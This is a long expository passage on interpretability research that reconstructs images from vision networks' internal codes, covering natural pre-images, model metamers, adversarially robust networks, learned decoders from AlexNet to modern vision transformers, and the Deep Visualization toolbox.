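Mahendran and Vedaldi also wanted pre-images that look like photographs, because a classifier's training doesn't determine how it should respond to anything else. They added two simple image priors to keep the search from ending in noise, and called the results natural pre-images.

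### Matching the code and keeping the image smooth

Write Φ₀ for the code of the original photograph at the chosen layer, and Φ(x) for the code of a candidate image x. The search looks for the image that minimizes

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x)

The first term is 0 if the codes match exactly and 1 if the candidate's code is all zeros. Dividing by ‖Φ₀‖² puts layers with large and small activations on the same scale. The two R terms are the priors, and the λs set their strength. The search uses only the code and these generic priors. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet, by contrast, also uses the switches from every pooling layer on the way down.

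The first prior, the α-norm, subtracts the mean from the image, raises the absolute value of each pixel to the power α, and adds up the results. Mahendran and Vedaldi set α to 6, so a pixel twice as far from the mean adds 64 times as much to the penalty. The penalty is small for values in the normal range and prohibitively large for extreme ones. Matching the code alone may not prevent extreme values, because a network that rescales its activations can give nearly the same output when the whole image is multiplied by a constant.

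The second prior, total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels:

R_V(x) = Σ ( (x_right − x)² + (x_below − x)² )^(β/2)

The sum runs over all pixels, separately for each colour. In a single row of pixels, this is the sum of the differences between neighbours, each raised to the power β. Suppose the code requires the middle pixel of a row of five to be 4, while the two ends are 0:

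| Row of pixels | Penalty with β = 1 | Penalty with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 32 |
| 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 | 8 | 16 |

With β = 1, the penalty depends only on the total rise and fall, so an isolated spike is penalized no more than a gradual slope. With β = 2, large jumps are penalized disproportionately, and splitting a change into two equal steps halves the penalty.

In a two-dimensional image, β = 1 can even favour spikes. A single pixel of value 4 surrounded by zeros has a penalty of about 13.7. Raising its four nearest neighbours to 1 increases the penalty to 18.8, because the change now runs along a longer boundary. With β = 2, the same adjustment lowers the penalty from 64 to 48. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet with β = 1, they saw such spikes at the positions the network samples when it downsamples. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges. Values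 below 1 match the statistics of real photographs better but make the spikes worse.

The search itself is ordinary gradient descent on the pixels:

1. Run the photograph through the network and store its code Φ₀.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Compute the code of the current image and the value E of the whole objective.
4. Use backpropagation to find the gradient ∇E with respect to the pixels.
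5. Update a running step, μ ← 0.9μ − η∇E, and add μ to the image.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a few hundred times, then reduce the step size η tenfold and continue until the image settles.

The running step, called momentum, averages recent gradients so that the search doesn't zigzag. Different noise in step 2 leads to a different reconstruction.

### Testing the method on hand-designed features

Before AlexNet, most vision systems used hand-designed image features. HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) divides an image into small cells, records the strength of the edges in each direction within each cell, and normalizes the result for contrast. Dense SIFT is similar but uses fewer directions and lighter normalization. Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt both as convolutional networks so that they could compute the gradient needed for the optimization.

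They measured error as the distance between the codes of the reconstruction and the original, divided by the average distance between the codes of different test photographs. At 100%, a reconstruction would be no closer to its target than another photograph typically is. Their comparison was HOGgle, a method trained specifically to invert HOG. Averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs, the errors were:

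| Features | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | HOGgle | 66.2% |
| HOG | Optimization | 28.1% |
| HOG with bilinear binning | Optimization | 10.7% |
| Dense SIFT | Optimization | 10.9% |

Standard HOG assigns each edge to one of 18 directions, while bilinear binning splits it between the two nearest, making the code much easier to match. HOGgle took two or three seconds per image, while optimization took a minute. HOGgle's developers had also tried direct optimization and found it no better than HOGgle. Mahendran and Vedaldi credit their success to the prior and an exact gradient.

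The last two rows have nearly equal errors, yet the dense SIFT reconstructions were much more detailed. The error measures only how well the search matched the code, so two reconstructions with equal errors can contain very different amounts of the picture.

### AlexNet layer by layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi then inverted each layer of a close copy of AlexNet for 100 photographs that the network hadn't seen in training. They tried three smoothing strengths, λ_V = 0.5, 5 and 50. The size of each code is included here for comparison with the input's 154,587 colour values.

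| Layer | Numbers in the code | Error, weak smoothing | Error, medium | Error, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 290,400 | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| conv2 | 186,624 | 12.4% | 20.0% | 39.7% |
| conv3 | 64,896 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| conv4 | 64,896 | 14.9% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| conv5 | 43,264 | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
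| fc8 | 1,000 | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

Mahendran and Vedaldi made their pictures with weak smoothing up to conv2, medium smoothing for conv3 and conv4, and strong smoothing from conv5 upwards. They chose these settings partly by eye, because they wanted images that people could interpret.

Optimization inverted the first few layers almost perfectly. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers still looked like the original photograph, though they became fuzzier in deeper layers. From fc6 upwards, the reconstructions contained arrangements of parts that were similar to those in the photograph but not the same. Even fc8, which has only one number per class, preserved some recognizable elements. The codes also captured distinctive features of an abstract pattern that belongs to none of the 1,000 classes.

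Fc8 has the lowest error in the table but some of the least faithful pictures, because the optimization adjusts 154,587 colour values to match only 1,000 numbers, and many different images match them closely. For example, if a code records only the average brightness of four pixels, the rows (8, 0, 0, 8) and (4, 4, 4, 4) both have the code 4. Reconstructing the first row from its code with a smoothness prior would give the second, which has zero error but loses the original pattern.

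With weak smoothing, the fc8 error falls from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the image barely resembles anything natural. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that such networks have "strong non-natural confounders", images with almost the right code that look wrong to people. The prior makes the match slightly worse but produces an image that people can interpret.

### What varies between reconstructions

Mahendran and Vedaldi made several reconstructions of the same photograph from each of the deeper layers, starting each one from different noise. The reconstructions differed more from one another as depth increased. For a photograph of a flamingo, the fc7 and fc8 codes gave images with several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. Since all these images have nearly the same code as the original, they are direct evidence that the code is invariant to large changes in layout.

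It is harder to show that a code has lost a detail of the photograph than that it has kept one. A detail that reappears in the reconstruction must have come from the code, because the priors contain no information about that photograph. But a missing detail may have been removed by the smoothing, or it may depend on the last few per cent of the code that the search failed to match. Dosovitskiy and Brox later inverted the same network with a different method and reached a different conclusion about how much colour and position its upper layers retain.

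Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted only the central 5 × 5 positions of each convolutional layer's code. Structure appeared in the middle of the image, while the prior flattened the regions that those units didn't depend on. The area with structure was sometimes much smaller than the theoretical receptive field. Zhou and colleagues found the same in their scene network by covering patches of the input. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions, however, the prior may also erase weak influences near the edge of the field.

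Mahendran and Vedaldi also separately inverted the two groups of early channels that AlexNet keeps on different graphics cards. The reconstructions show that one group preserves mostly smooth areas of colour, while the other preserves fine detail in brightness. Krizhevsky and colleagues had seen a similar division in the first-layer filters.

### One method for three kinds of picture

In a longer study, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, extended the method to activation maximization and a third technique, which they named caricaturization. All three use the same priors and nearly the same search. For the two new ones, they replaced the distance between codes with

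−⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ / Z

where Z is a constant that sets the scale. If Φ₀ has a 1 for one unit and zeros elsewhere, minimizing this expression maximizes that unit's activation, as in Erhan and colleagues' method. For a caricature, Φ₀ is the code of a photograph with its negative entries set to zero, and the search starts from the photograph itself. If a code is (5, 1, 0), raising the first activation counts five times as much as raising the second, and the third doesn't count. The search therefore exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to most strongly.

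Mahendran and Vedaldi made caricatures of a photograph of a red fox using VGG-M, a network similar to AlexNet but more accurate. Caricatures from conv2 strengthened long lines, those from conv4 round shapes, and those from conv5 the fox's head. Caricatures from the fully connected layers filled the background with more fox heads.

*Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), inspired caricaturization. The post had made such pictures famous a year earlier, in June 2015. It described choosing a layer and changing a photograph to enhance whatever that layer detects. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a bird, a small change makes it more birdlike, which strengthens the layer's response and leads to further changes until a detailed bird appears. Their network had learned mostly from pictures of animals, so animals appeared in the clouds. Two weeks later, they announced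 code for making such images in *DeepDream* (2015), and the technique is now known by that name.

Mordvintsev and his co-authors also used activation maximization to look for mistakes in what a network had learned. The images of dumbbells they generated from noise included muscular arms, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. They too reported that starting from noise works badly without a prior that makes neighbouring pixels correlate.

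Mahendran and Vedaldi took another regularizer, called jitter, from the Google post. Jitter shifts the image by a small random amount before each step, so that the result can't depend on exactly how the network's sampling grid falls on the pixels. It made the images crisper, especially in activation maximization.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also searched for images that maximized the activation of single units in the convolutional layers, without hand-picking the units. The resulting patterns were complex but mostly had no obvious meaning. They found this unsurprising if, as Szegedy and colleagues thought, meaning depends on several activations together. For one unit, searches from four random starting points produced what looked like four versions of a vehicle's wheel.

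### Checking the reconstructions

In the longer study, Mahendran and Vedaldi also tested whether reconstructions with errors of 10% to 20% were accurate enough to trust. They fed the reconstructions back into AlexNet and checked whether it gave them the same label as the original photographs. With suitable smoothing, it did more than 80% of the time for most layers. Odd-looking reconstructions with scrambled parts often got the same label as well.

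Mahendran and Vedaldi also reconstructed each of 24 photographs from 24 random starts. The errors for a given photograph varied very little, except with the strongest smoothing in the deepest layers. The differences between reconstructions of the same photograph therefore weren't usually due to some searches getting stuck at a poor match.

To test the prior, Mahendran and Vedaldi showed pairs of reconstructions to 13 people with little or no knowledge of this research and asked which image's content was easier to understand. For all four layers tested, people preferred at least some smoothing to none, and for the deepest layers they preferred a lot. This supports using the prior to make readable pictures, but it can't show that those pictures are typical of the images that share a code.

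VGG-VD-16, a much deeper network, preserved details such as the fox's nose and eyes in higher layers than VGG-M did. But its fc7 reconstructions were often enlarged. A monkey's eye came out about 20% bigger than in the original, and the patches in a piece of abstract art about 70% bigger. Across reconstructions of the abstract art, the texture stayed similar but the number, direction and colour of the edges varied.

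### Metamers and human perception

Reconstructions from a deep layer that show a flamingo in various positions might suggest that the network ignores the same changes as people do. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this without a prior. They made images that produce nearly the same code as a photograph at a given layer, and called them model metamers. In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart because they produce the same response at some stage of the senses.

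Their search also started from noise, but it ran for 24,000 steps and minimized only the difference between the codes. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training images, and the network assigned both to the same category. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, chair or truck.

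People easily recognized metamers from early layers. Recognition declined with depth in all ten standard vision networks and was close to chance for the last layers, although the networks still labelled the images correctly. Many of the metamers from late layers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results, so neither labels nor a preference for texture explains the decline.

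Feather and colleagues also repeated the test on AlexNet with Mahendran and Vedaldi's two priors. The priors made the metamers more recognizable, though still much less recognizable than natural photographs, and tended to worsen the match between the codes. With the strongest smoothing, only 2 of 400 metamers from the first layer met the criteria. The researchers think a prior defeats the purpose of their test because it hides how far a network's invariances diverge from human ones.

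These results are compatible with the 2015 reconstructions. If the image is known to be a photograph, the code narrows down what it shows, and a prior helps to recover that information. But the images with almost the same code include far stranger ones than photographs with their parts rearranged, as Mahendran and Vedaldi had already seen when they weakened the smoothing. Their reconstructions show only some of AlexNet's invariances, because the prior favors images that look natural.

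Many of the strange images seem to be specific to one network. Feather and colleagues found that other networks generally couldn't recognize late metamers from one standard network either, and that people had trouble with the same metamers as the other networks did. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. Late metamers of single networks were again unrecognizable, but a search that matched the codes of several networks, switching between them every few steps, could produce natural-looking images, so the additional networks in effect partly replaced the prior.

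Each person may have peculiar invariances as well. Feather and colleagues couldn't test this because nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain. *MAME* describes how to search for human metamers using people's judgements instead.

### Networks trained to resist small changes

The strange pre-images also depend on how the network was trained. In adversarial training, each step looks for the small change to a photograph that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the changed photograph correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues inverted networks trained this way, known as robust networks, without an image prior.

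They took two photographs and changed the first until its code in the layer just before the class scores matched the second's. In a standard network, the result still looked almost exactly like the first photograph. In a robust network, it came to resemble the second. This also worked when they started from random noise, and for photographs of classes that weren't in the training data.

To test whether the robust network simply makes the search take larger steps, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the first photograph could change. Within a small limit, the search could closely match the standard network's code, but it couldn't match the robust network's until the limit was much larger than the changes used in that network's training. The two networks therefore differ in which images they give similar codes, and adversarial training acts a little like an image prior built into the weights.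 Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues found in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) that robust codes are also easier to invert with a simple second network trained for the purpose.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable in Feather and colleagues' experiments as well, while training on random changes of the same size did not help in the same way. Metamers from late layers were still less recognizable than natural photographs. Among robust networks, those that resisted attacks better did not reliably have more recognizable metamers, so resistance to attacks alone does not explain the improvement. Modifying AlexNet to reduce aliasing, the fault Zeiler and Fergus had noticed in its second layer, made metamers from the middle layers clearly more recognizable but hardly improved those from the end of the network.

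Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, showed how much the apparent match between a network's invariances and human perception depends on the search used to reconstruct images. They asked people whether a reconstruction looked more like the original image or the noise the search started from. Without a prior, people chose the original for 0% to 5% of reconstructions from three standard ImageNet networks, and for 93% to 99.5% of those from three robust ones. Adding a prior that favours natural images gave even a standard network's reconstruction some of the original's colours.

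Nanda and colleagues then reversed the prior to favour images that an automatic measure of visual similarity rated as different from the original. Even the robust networks then gave reconstructions that looked nothing like the original, though the codes still matched. A network can therefore seem to share nearly all or almost none of our invariances, depending on which pre-images the search favours. They recommend using no prior when comparing networks.

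Even without a prior, gradient descent from noise doesn't sample a network's metamers evenly, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers with images from a gradient-free search designed to explore invariances more widely, and found that the metamers stayed much closer to the original photograph. For the late layers of a standard network, other networks recognized the images from the gradient-free search far more often than the metamers. So the noise-like metamers don't show all of a layer's invariances either.

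## Recovering an image with a second network: Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a new search for every image and needed a hand-made prior to keep the result from becoming noise. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) instead trained a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct an image from a layer's code. Its reconstructions were blurrier than Mahendran and Vedaldi's, but they kept the colours and rough positions of objects even from fc8, where the earlier ones had lost both.

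### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox left AlexNet (in its CaffeNet version) unchanged and trained a separate decoder for each layer on ImageNet's training photographs. If x is a photograph, φ its code and f the decoder, training adjusts the decoder's weights to minimize

the average of ‖x − f(φ)‖²

The error is thus a difference between two images, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's search minimized a difference between two codes.

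A decoder uses up-convolutional layers to produce a large grid of pixels from a small grid of activations, or from activations that aren't arranged in a grid. Each of these layers doubles the width and height of its input by placing every value in the top left corner of a 2 × 2 block of zeros, then applies an ordinary convolution, which fills in the gaps. The fc8 decoder first passes the 1,000 class scores through three fully connected layers. It arranges the 4,096 results as a 4 × 4 grid with 256 channels, then doubles the grid's width and height five times to reach 128 × 128 pixels.

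Training a decoder takes 15 to 60 passes through the photographs, but a trained decoder reconstructs an image in about 5 milliseconds on a graphics card. Dosovitskiy and Brox report that Mahendran and Vedaldi's search takes 6 seconds, about 1,200 times as long.

The decoder also works for features that have no usable gradient, such as local binary patterns (LBP), because it needs only examples of images and their features. LBP compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, records which are brighter, and counts the resulting patterns in each cell of the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually alters none of these comparisons, so a gradient search has no direction to follow.

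### Why the reconstructions are blurred

Many photographs can share a code, and the decoder has to give the same output for all of them. Let c be that output, and let m be the average of all natural images with the code, weighted by how common they are. Averaging over those images,

E‖x − c‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − c‖²

The cross term is zero because the deviations from m average to zero. Only the last term depends on the decoder, and it is zero when c = m. The best possible output is therefore the average m, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image.

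Suppose a code records that a row of five pixels changes from black (0) to white (8), but not where the edge falls. The row is then equally likely to be (0, 8, 8, 8, 8), (0, 0, 8, 8, 8), (0, 0, 0, 8, 8) or (0, 0, 0, 0, 8).

| Output | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 8, 8, 8 (one of the possible rows) | 64 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 (the average of all four) | 40 |

The average has a smooth ramp where each real row has a sharp edge. The more edge positions are consistent with the code, the longer the ramp, so the amount of blur indicates how imprecisely the code specifies the edge's position. Uncertainty about colour can leave outlines sharp. If half the matching photographs show a red car and half a green one, the average shows a car in a dull mixture of the two colours.

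The average usually isn't a natural image, and encoding it may not give back the code it was reconstructed from. It also doesn't show how the possible images differ. For this reason, Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, called blur a useful but coarse measure. A real decoder only approximates the average, so it may add some of the blur itself.

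### Colour pictures from greyscale features

Dosovitskiy and Brox measured error as the distance between a reconstruction and its original, divided by the average distance between test photographs. The decoder's error was 0.24 for HOG, 0.28 for SIFT and 0.38 for LBP. On HOG, Mahendran and Vedaldi's method had an error of 0.63 and HOGgle 0.61. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions had matched the original's HOG code much more closely than HOGgle's, but they were no closer to the photograph itself. The measure favours the decoder, which was trained to minimize this kind of error.

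All these features came from greyscale versions of the photographs, yet the decoders produced colour images. Sky, sea, grass and trees often had the right colours. Other things, such as people, were sometimes left partly grey and occasionally given a wrong colour. Since the features contain no colour, the correct colours must come from what the decoder learned about photographs in training.

The HOG decoder also got overall brightness right, although HOG normalizes brightness away. To test whether a trace had survived the normalization, Dosovitskiy and Brox multiplied the input image by 10 and by 0.1. The reconstruction hardly changed, which rules out a surviving trace. They suggest that the decoder infers which regions are dark by adding up edges across the image and by using the image's content.

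Learned reconstructions are harder to interpret than Mahendran and Vedaldi's. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a hand-made smoothness prior, which can't supply green grass, so any green in their pictures had to come from the code. In a decoder's picture, the green may come from the code or from what the decoder learned in training.

### What survives in AlexNet

Reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers look very similar to the originals, though they gradually lose fine detail with depth. The largest loss comes between conv5 and fc6, where the error roughly doubles. Reconstructions from fc7 and fc8 are blurry but still show the colours and the approximate placement of large objects. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that the upper layers are much less invariant to colour and pose than one might expect.

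Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained autoencoders with the same architecture, in which AlexNet's weights were trained along with the decoder's. These could reconstruct an image almost perfectly from conv5. Their reconstructions from the fully connected layers were blurred, but far less than those from the original AlexNet. Layers of that size can therefore hold much more of the image than AlexNet keeps in them. The difference between the reconstructions is an estimate of what AlexNet discards because it is trained only to label images correctly.

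The autoencoders did surprisingly badly at conv1 and best at conv4. Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute the poor conv1 result to the first layer's four-pixel step and the pooling after it, which lose detail that a shallow decoder can't restore. Without the four-pixel step, the error was much lower. Zeiler and Fergus had attributed the aliasing they saw in conv2 to the same step.

### The recoloured apple

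Dosovitskiy and Brox tested whether the colours recovered from fc8 came from the code or from the decoder's training, as the green grass in the HOG pictures did. They changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make a green and a blue version. The reconstructions from fc8 reproduced the colour of each version. Training alone would not have led the decoder to colour an apple blue, so the colour must have been in the code.

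They then tested which fc8 values held this information by reconstructing each apple from the five largest alone, with the rest set to zero, and from all the values except those five. The five largest mattered little, and most of the information about the image was in the scores of classes to which AlexNet assigned low probabilities.

This fits the idea, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean called "dark knowledge", that the small probabilities a classifier gives to wrong labels contain a lot of information about the input. The decoder receives the scores before softmax, where small probabilities are easy to tell apart. Probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion are both close to zero, but their scores differ by 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000.

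The comparison is a little unfair to the top five, because it compares 5 numbers with 995. Setting 995 scores to zero also creates a code unlike any the decoder was trained on, and zero isn't a neutral value in fc8, where scores can be negative. Training a new decoder on each part of the code would be a better test. Nash and colleagues did find that even the ten scores of a digit classifier preserve the style and slant of the handwriting, although neither is included in the labels.

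### Which units are active, and how strongly

Dosovitskiy and Brox also altered the codes to see what the decoder relied on. In one test, they replaced every non-zero activation with the same positive number, chosen to keep the code's norm unchanged. For example, the code (0, 3, 0, 4) becomes (0, 3.54, 0, 3.54). In another test, they set a random half of the entries to zero and rescaled the rest.

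Making all the active units equal hardly affected reconstructions from fc6 and fc7, while removing a random half of the entries did more damage. The greater damage from removal is surprising because AlexNet was trained with random halves of these two layers switched off. At fc6, nearly all the recoverable information lies in which units are active. The exact values still seem to indicate which units matter most, since removing the weaker half of the active units and equalizing the rest did little damage. The autoencoders were very sensitive to such changes, so this on-or-off code seems to be a product of AlexNet's training.

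Blending the codes of two photographs at conv5 made the decoder produce one photograph laid over the other, while blending them at fc6 made one image gradually morph into the other.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also decoded random codes, drawing each entry independently from the values it takes on real photographs. Random conv5 codes produced images resembling abstract art, but random codes for the fully connected layers produced somewhat realistic scenes. No photograph had produced these codes, so the realism came largely from the decoder's learned prior. When they activated a single fc8 unit, such as "apple", the picture resembled an average of the class's photographs more than a typical apple, and for some classes it was unrecognizable.

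### Why the two inversions disagreed

Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions of AlexNet's upper layers are sharper than the decoder's, but they lose colour and position completely, as Dosovitskiy and Brox point out. The two methods are looking for different images:

| | Mahendran and Vedaldi | Dosovitskiy and Brox |
|---|---|---|
| Error minimized | between codes | between images |
| Prior | smoothness and moderate pixel values | learned from photographs |
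| Ideal result | one image that matches the code | average of the photographs that match the code |

A code can contain a colour but constrain it only weakly. Suppose a red apple has the code (10, 0.2) and a blue apple the code (10, −0.2), where the second entry records colour. The codes differ by only 4% of their length, so a search that stops 5% short of a perfect match could end with either colour, and a smoothness prior does not favour either one. But the wrong colour produces a large error in the image, so a decoder trained on many photographs will learn to use the second entry even when it is small.

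Neither group tested this explanation, but it fits their results. Mahendran and Vedaldi's searches didn't exactly match the codes of the fully connected layers, so they could lose a colour that was only weakly recorded. The flamingos they found in several positions suggest that these codes record layout weakly too. The decoder's pictures show that real photographs with the same code tend to have similar colours, with objects in roughly the same positions. AlexNet's upper layers therefore keep this information, but in a form that a search can easily miss.

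### Decoders that produce sharp images

Nash and colleagues trained decoders that give a probability distribution over images, p(x | h), for a code h. Squared error is the special case in which this distribution is a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. With a more flexible distribution, one can draw several sharp images for the same code and see what varies between them. It also gives a lower bound on the mutual information, the amount that the code reveals about the image:

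I(x; h) ≥ H(x) + the average of log p(x | h)

H(x) measures how uncertain the image is before the code is known, and the bound gets tighter as the decoder improves. Their small classifiers lost by far the most information between the first two convolutional layers, although the sampled images began to vary most in later ones. People may therefore be poor judges of how much information a reconstruction has lost.

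Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed 64 × 64-pixel images from the class scores of newer ImageNet networks in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021). They trained their decoder against a second network that classified images by whether they looked real and matched the scores. Four people compared the decoder's reconstructions with those from Dosovitskiy and Brox's sharper 2016 method, and judged the new ones closer to the original 87.5% of the time. An automatic measure of visual similarity slightly favoured the older method, which had been trained on a very similar measure.

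Teterwak and colleagues concluded that earlier pictures from class scores looked poor because the decoders were weak, not because the scores lacked the information. Their reconstructions generally preserved colour, texture and background, but not left-right orientation, exact positions or the number of objects. This fits Dosovitskiy and Brox's finding that only rough position survives. The classifiers may have lost orientation and exact position because they were trained on mirrored and shifted copies of the photographs.

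However, a picture can look convincing without matching the code well. When Teterwak and colleagues put reconstructions of correctly classified images back into the classifier, it gave the right label for only 54% of them, and for 49% with a network that had no adversarial training. By contrast, Mahendran and Vedaldi's odd-looking reconstructions had mostly kept their labels.

### Modern vision networks

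Recent decoders mostly work on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025), Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues trained decoders with squared error, as Dosovitskiy and Brox had. They compared SigLIP, which learned only to match images with captions, with SigLIP2, which has the same architecture but also learned tasks such as filling in hidden parts of an image. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were significantly closer to the originals at all resolutions tested. The additional tasks probably explain the difference, although the networks' training captions also differed somewhat.

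Allakhverdov and colleagues also found a more general version of the apple result. Using 1,024 photographs, they estimated a single rotation-like matrix that turns SigLIP2's code for an image into its code for the same image with red and blue swapped. When they applied the matrix to the codes of new photographs, the decoder produced pictures with the two colours swapped. The decoder had never trained on swapped images, so the swapped colours can't have come from its training.

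Searching for a matching image is still unreliable for some of these networks. *Readout Representation* (2025) describes searches on the features of CLIP, another network that matches images with captions, with an untrained network as the image prior. These searches often produced an image of a single uniform colour. However, decoders trained by Allakhverdov and colleagues could reconstruct images from other versions of CLIP, so the uniform images are poor evidence that CLIP discards all other information about the image.

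Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, used a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. They took one already trained to make realistic pictures and added a part that steers it with the last grid of activations in a classifier. Their aim was a natural image with similar features, not an exact copy of the photograph. To test this, they put 10,000 generated images back into each classifier. They also trained versions that received only the average of the activations over all positions:

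| Classifier | Feature similarity, full grid | Same top label, full grid | Feature similarity, average only | Same top label, average only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.09 | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 0.18 | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 0.14 | 23% |

Similarity here is the cosine between the original and new activations at each position, where 1 is a perfect match. Images from the two newer networks, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, were close to the originals even in colour and fine detail. Images from the older ResNet50 usually had the right content and layout but matched colours and textures less well. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the networks' features. Even so, an image with a similarity of 0.6 could contain many details that the diffusion model added and that were not in the original.

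Engineers now also use such decoders to build image generators. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on three unchanged vision networks and compared them with SD-VAE, a widely used image compressor trained specifically for reconstruction. The rFID scores (lower is better) were 0.16 for MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden patches; 0.49 for DINOv2, which learned without labels; 0.53 for SigLIP2; and 0.62 for SD-VAE. But rFID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, so a decoder can score well by producing realistic details that differ from those in the original photographs.

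A pixel-by-pixel comparison shows more about what a code keeps. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, found that summing the features of several late layers gave much better reconstructions than the last layer alone. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, averaged all 23 layers they used from DINOv3-L, a successor to DINOv2, and reached 27.0 decibels, a typical pixel error of about 4% of the full brightness range. Using only the last seven layers lowered the result by 4.5 decibels and raised the error to about 7%. The five layers nearest the input contributed most. So the modern network still loses detail with depth, as AlexNet does, but its layers together preserve a photograph quite accurately.

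Even an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a network uses the information it has kept. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, makes this point about decoding methods in general. For example, a decoder can work out roughly where an object was from the scores of unlikely classes in fc8, AlexNet's last layer, but AlexNet's top label depends only on which score is highest.

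## Live activations and regularized images: Yosinski and colleagues, 2015

Reconstructing an image from a layer's code shows what the layer as a whole retains, but not what each channel responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, a workshop paper by Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, introduced two open-source tools for studying individual channels. One displays a network's activations live as it processes video from a camera. The other generates images by activation maximization, using regularizers to keep the images from turning into noise.

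### Watching a network respond to a camera

In *Playing with Convnets*, Yosinski and Lipson had already connected a video camera to a trained network at a 2014 conference so that visitors could see the activations they caused in real time. They thought it was a shame that people usually saw only these networks' error rates.

The 2015 toolbox displays a near-copy of AlexNet one layer at a time. Conv5 appears as 256 small grey pictures, one for each channel, laid out like the camera image. When the user selects a channel, the toolbox enlarges its picture and adds four other displays:

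- the parts of the current camera image that drive the channel, traced back with Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet
- nine synthetic images that activate the channel strongly
- the nine patches from the training photographs that activate it most
- the deconvnet projections of those nine patches

The toolbox computes only the activations and the tracing live. Running 1.3 million training photographs through the network and finding the top nine patches for every unit took 40 hours, according to the toolbox's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *DeepVis Toolbox*. The toolbox therefore loads these patches and the synthetic images from files. People studying their own network can watch its activations straight away but have to compute the other images themselves.

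Yosinski and colleagues divide methods for studying single neurons into two groups. Dataset-centric methods run data through the network, for example to collect the images that most activate a neuron or to trace the activation back to pixels with a deconvnet. Network-centric methods, such as Erhan and colleagues' activation maximization, need only the network. The toolbox shows both kinds side by side, so users can see with one what the other doesn't show.

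### Faces, flowers and a noisy camera

The benefit is clearest for two conv5 channels. The top nine patches for one of them, conv5_151, all show human faces, but the channel also responded to a cat's face on camera and to lions' faces in a photograph the group loaded. It kept responding as faces changed in size, pose and lighting. ImageNet has no face class, but many of its photographs contain faces, and the group suggests that the network learned to detect them because they help to identify other things.

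The top nine patches for conv5_2 all show dog faces. But the channel also responded to flowers printed on a blanket in the camera's view, and flowers are partly visible in its synthetic images. The patches and their projections contain no flowers, so someone who looked only at the patches would have called conv5_2 a dog-face detector.

Yosinski and colleagues also reported detectors for text, fruit and shoulders in the later convolutional layers. They were surprised that so many channels seemed to correspond to one natural thing, though they noted that not all did. Their view of single channels is closer to Zhou and colleagues' than to Szegedy and colleagues'.

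The last three layers were less steady than conv5, where many channels responded steadily. The network was often correct and highly confident on photographs from the web. But a typical camera view of a person contains none of the 1,000 classes, and on such views the predicted probabilities changed with the slightest change in the input, often just because of camera noise. Fc6 and fc7 also fluctuated.

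Part of this may come from softmax. If the two highest scores are 3.0 and 2.9, noise that shifts them by 0.2 can change the top label. If one score leads by 8, its class has about 3,000 times the probability of the runner-up, and the same noise hardly matters. Softmax doesn't explain the fluctuations in fc6 and fc7, which come before the class scores.

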